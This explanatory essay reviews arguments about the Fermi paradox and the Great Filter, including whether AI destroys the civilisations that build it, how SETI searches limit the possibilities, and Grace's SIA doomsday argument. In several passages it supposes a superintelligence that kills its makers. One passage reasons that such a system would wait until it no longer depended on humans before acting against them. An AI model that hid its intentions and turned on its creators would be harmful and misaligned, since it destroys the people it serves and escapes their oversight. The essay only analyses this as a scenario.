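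Garrett estimates that a civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times the number of years each one transmits, which gives one or two. Radio searches would probably miss them.

The same figures create a problem for him. If 0.01 civilisations arise each year, about 100 million have arisen in our galaxy in 10 billion years. If AI had destroyed 99.9% of them, 100,000 would have survived, and any of those could have settled the galaxy. AI would have to destroy all but about one in 100 million to leave a single survivor on average. If he had used the much lower values for life and intelligence that he says biologists suggest, he would have needed no filter.

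A further objection is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. If they went on to settle the galaxy, astronomers should see the machines instead of their makers.

Garrett replies that the makers and their machines may perish together. That makes sense for a nuclear war, which could destroy the computers and power stations that early AI systems need, but less sense for a biological virus, which would not harm a machine. A superintelligence might still depend on its makers to run the factories, but it would have a strong reason to wait until it could do without them.

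In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) replies that civilisations die out because medicine and contraception lead people to have fewer children. Machines take over more of the work as the population shrinks, but they remain tools and stop when the last of their makers dies. He argues that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But a probe that mines asteroids and copies itself does not need to be conscious. Falling birth rates are also an unreliable filter, because any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population.

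These possibilities have opposite implications for the cosmic claim. If superintelligence usually kills its makers and then stays quiet, the universe may have produced it millions of times, but if simpler AI systems usually start a war first, perhaps nobody has ever built it. Humans would see no sign of other civilizations in either case.

### Quiet, patient or overlooked

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines expand, but quietly, because their industry would aim to preserve life and knowledge instead of using as much energy as possible. Any one civilisation could choose this, but it explains the silence only if hardly any choose differently.

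*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) describes an explanation for the silence that does not require civilisations to share motives. If something tends to destroy species that advertise themselves, mostly quiet ones will be left, whatever their original motives. Species that suspect this may also choose to hide. But this explains the silence only if the destroyers stay hidden too. Hanson asks why probes built to destroy other life would not also settle the places they visited, which would let them build more probes and deny resources to rivals.

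*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially, so they either slow down or collapse. Slower growth would only delay their spread across the galaxy, since a civilisation that spread at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light would still cross it in a billion years.

Machines might also be waiting for the universe to cool as it expands, an idea called the aestivation hypothesis after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation that saved its energy until space was a thousand times colder could erase up to a thousand times as many bits with it. But stars would keep burning fuel in the meantime, and rivals could take anything left unguarded. The civilisation would therefore have good reason to gather matter or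 put out stars before becoming dormant, and astronomers might notice this activity.

Humans may not have looked hard enough. In 2020 Breakthrough Listen, a large radio search, published observations of 1,327 nearby stars, about one in every 200 million stars in the galaxy. The observations covered frequencies from 1.10 to 3.45 gigahertz. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that radio emissions like those of present-day Earth would be detectable only out to about 59 light years.

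Searches for large structures reach much further. A civilisation that used a large share of a star's light would have to release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. The Ĝ survey checked 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. In 2024 another search, Project Hephaistos, found seven candidates among about five million stars in our galaxy, but radio astronomers soon found that distant background galaxies could explain at least some of them. A civilisation that used 1% of its star's light could have escaped both searches.

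*Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) argues from the absence of visitors. Oxygen has made Earth recognisable as a living planet for about 2 billion years, and in that time millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light years. Any curious civilisation around one of those stars that could travel would have had an obvious place to visit. Objects left on Earth's surface rarely survive for more than a few million years, so an ancient visit could easily have left no lasting trace, but settlers who stayed would be much harder to overlook.

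### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

*SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) argues that anyone who accepts SIA should expect most of the filter to lie in our future. SIA favours hypotheses with more observers like us, and many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late. The table compares two possibilities for a region with a trillion planets.

| | Filter behind us | Filter ahead of us |
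|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 1 billion |
| Chance that each one expands | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Expected number that expand | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An empty sky is equally likely whether the Great Filter is behind us or ahead of us, so the silence does not favour either possibility. But if the filter is ahead, a billion times as many civilisations reach our stage. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses with more observers like us, so someone who accepts it and was 99.9% sure that the filter was behind us should become almost certain that it is ahead.

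Grace's 2010 thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applies three rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Two of them, including the self-indication assumption (SIA), reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), gives different answers for some choices of the numbers. Hanson accepted the argument from SIA in a post titled *Very Bad News*.

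The argument also counts against AI that expands to other stars. If civilisations like ours are common and almost none of them spreads, then almost none has built a superintelligence that is both able and inclined to do so. An AI that wiped out its makers and then colonised the galaxy could not be the late filter, because we would see it. The argument does not rule out superintelligence that stays in its own star system.

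*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on timing. If civilisations had only just become possible, many could exist now without any having had time to spread. SIA would also favour that explanation, which needs no late filter. But spreading across a galaxy takes perhaps 10 million years, so civilisations all over the galaxy would have to reach our stage within about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something triggered them all at once.

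Shulman and Bostrom have a different reservation. Grace's argument should lower people's confidence in expansive AI less if they find other explanations for the universe's silence plausible. For example, interstellar travel might be impossible for anyone, or older civilisations might stop newcomers from doing anything conspicuous.

They also think that simulations may make Grace's argument irrelevant. If we are simulated, as SIA implies we almost certainly are, the empty sky is part of the simulation and tells us little about the universe outside it. Whoever runs the simulation would need vast computing resources and probably advanced AI, so SIA would favour the existence of advanced AI, which Grace's argument counts against. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* develops this reply. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which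 builds on the model of Hanson and colleagues, likewise reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. Someone who accepts SIA can resist the reply only by being certain that nobody can simulate a conscious person or that nobody ever would.
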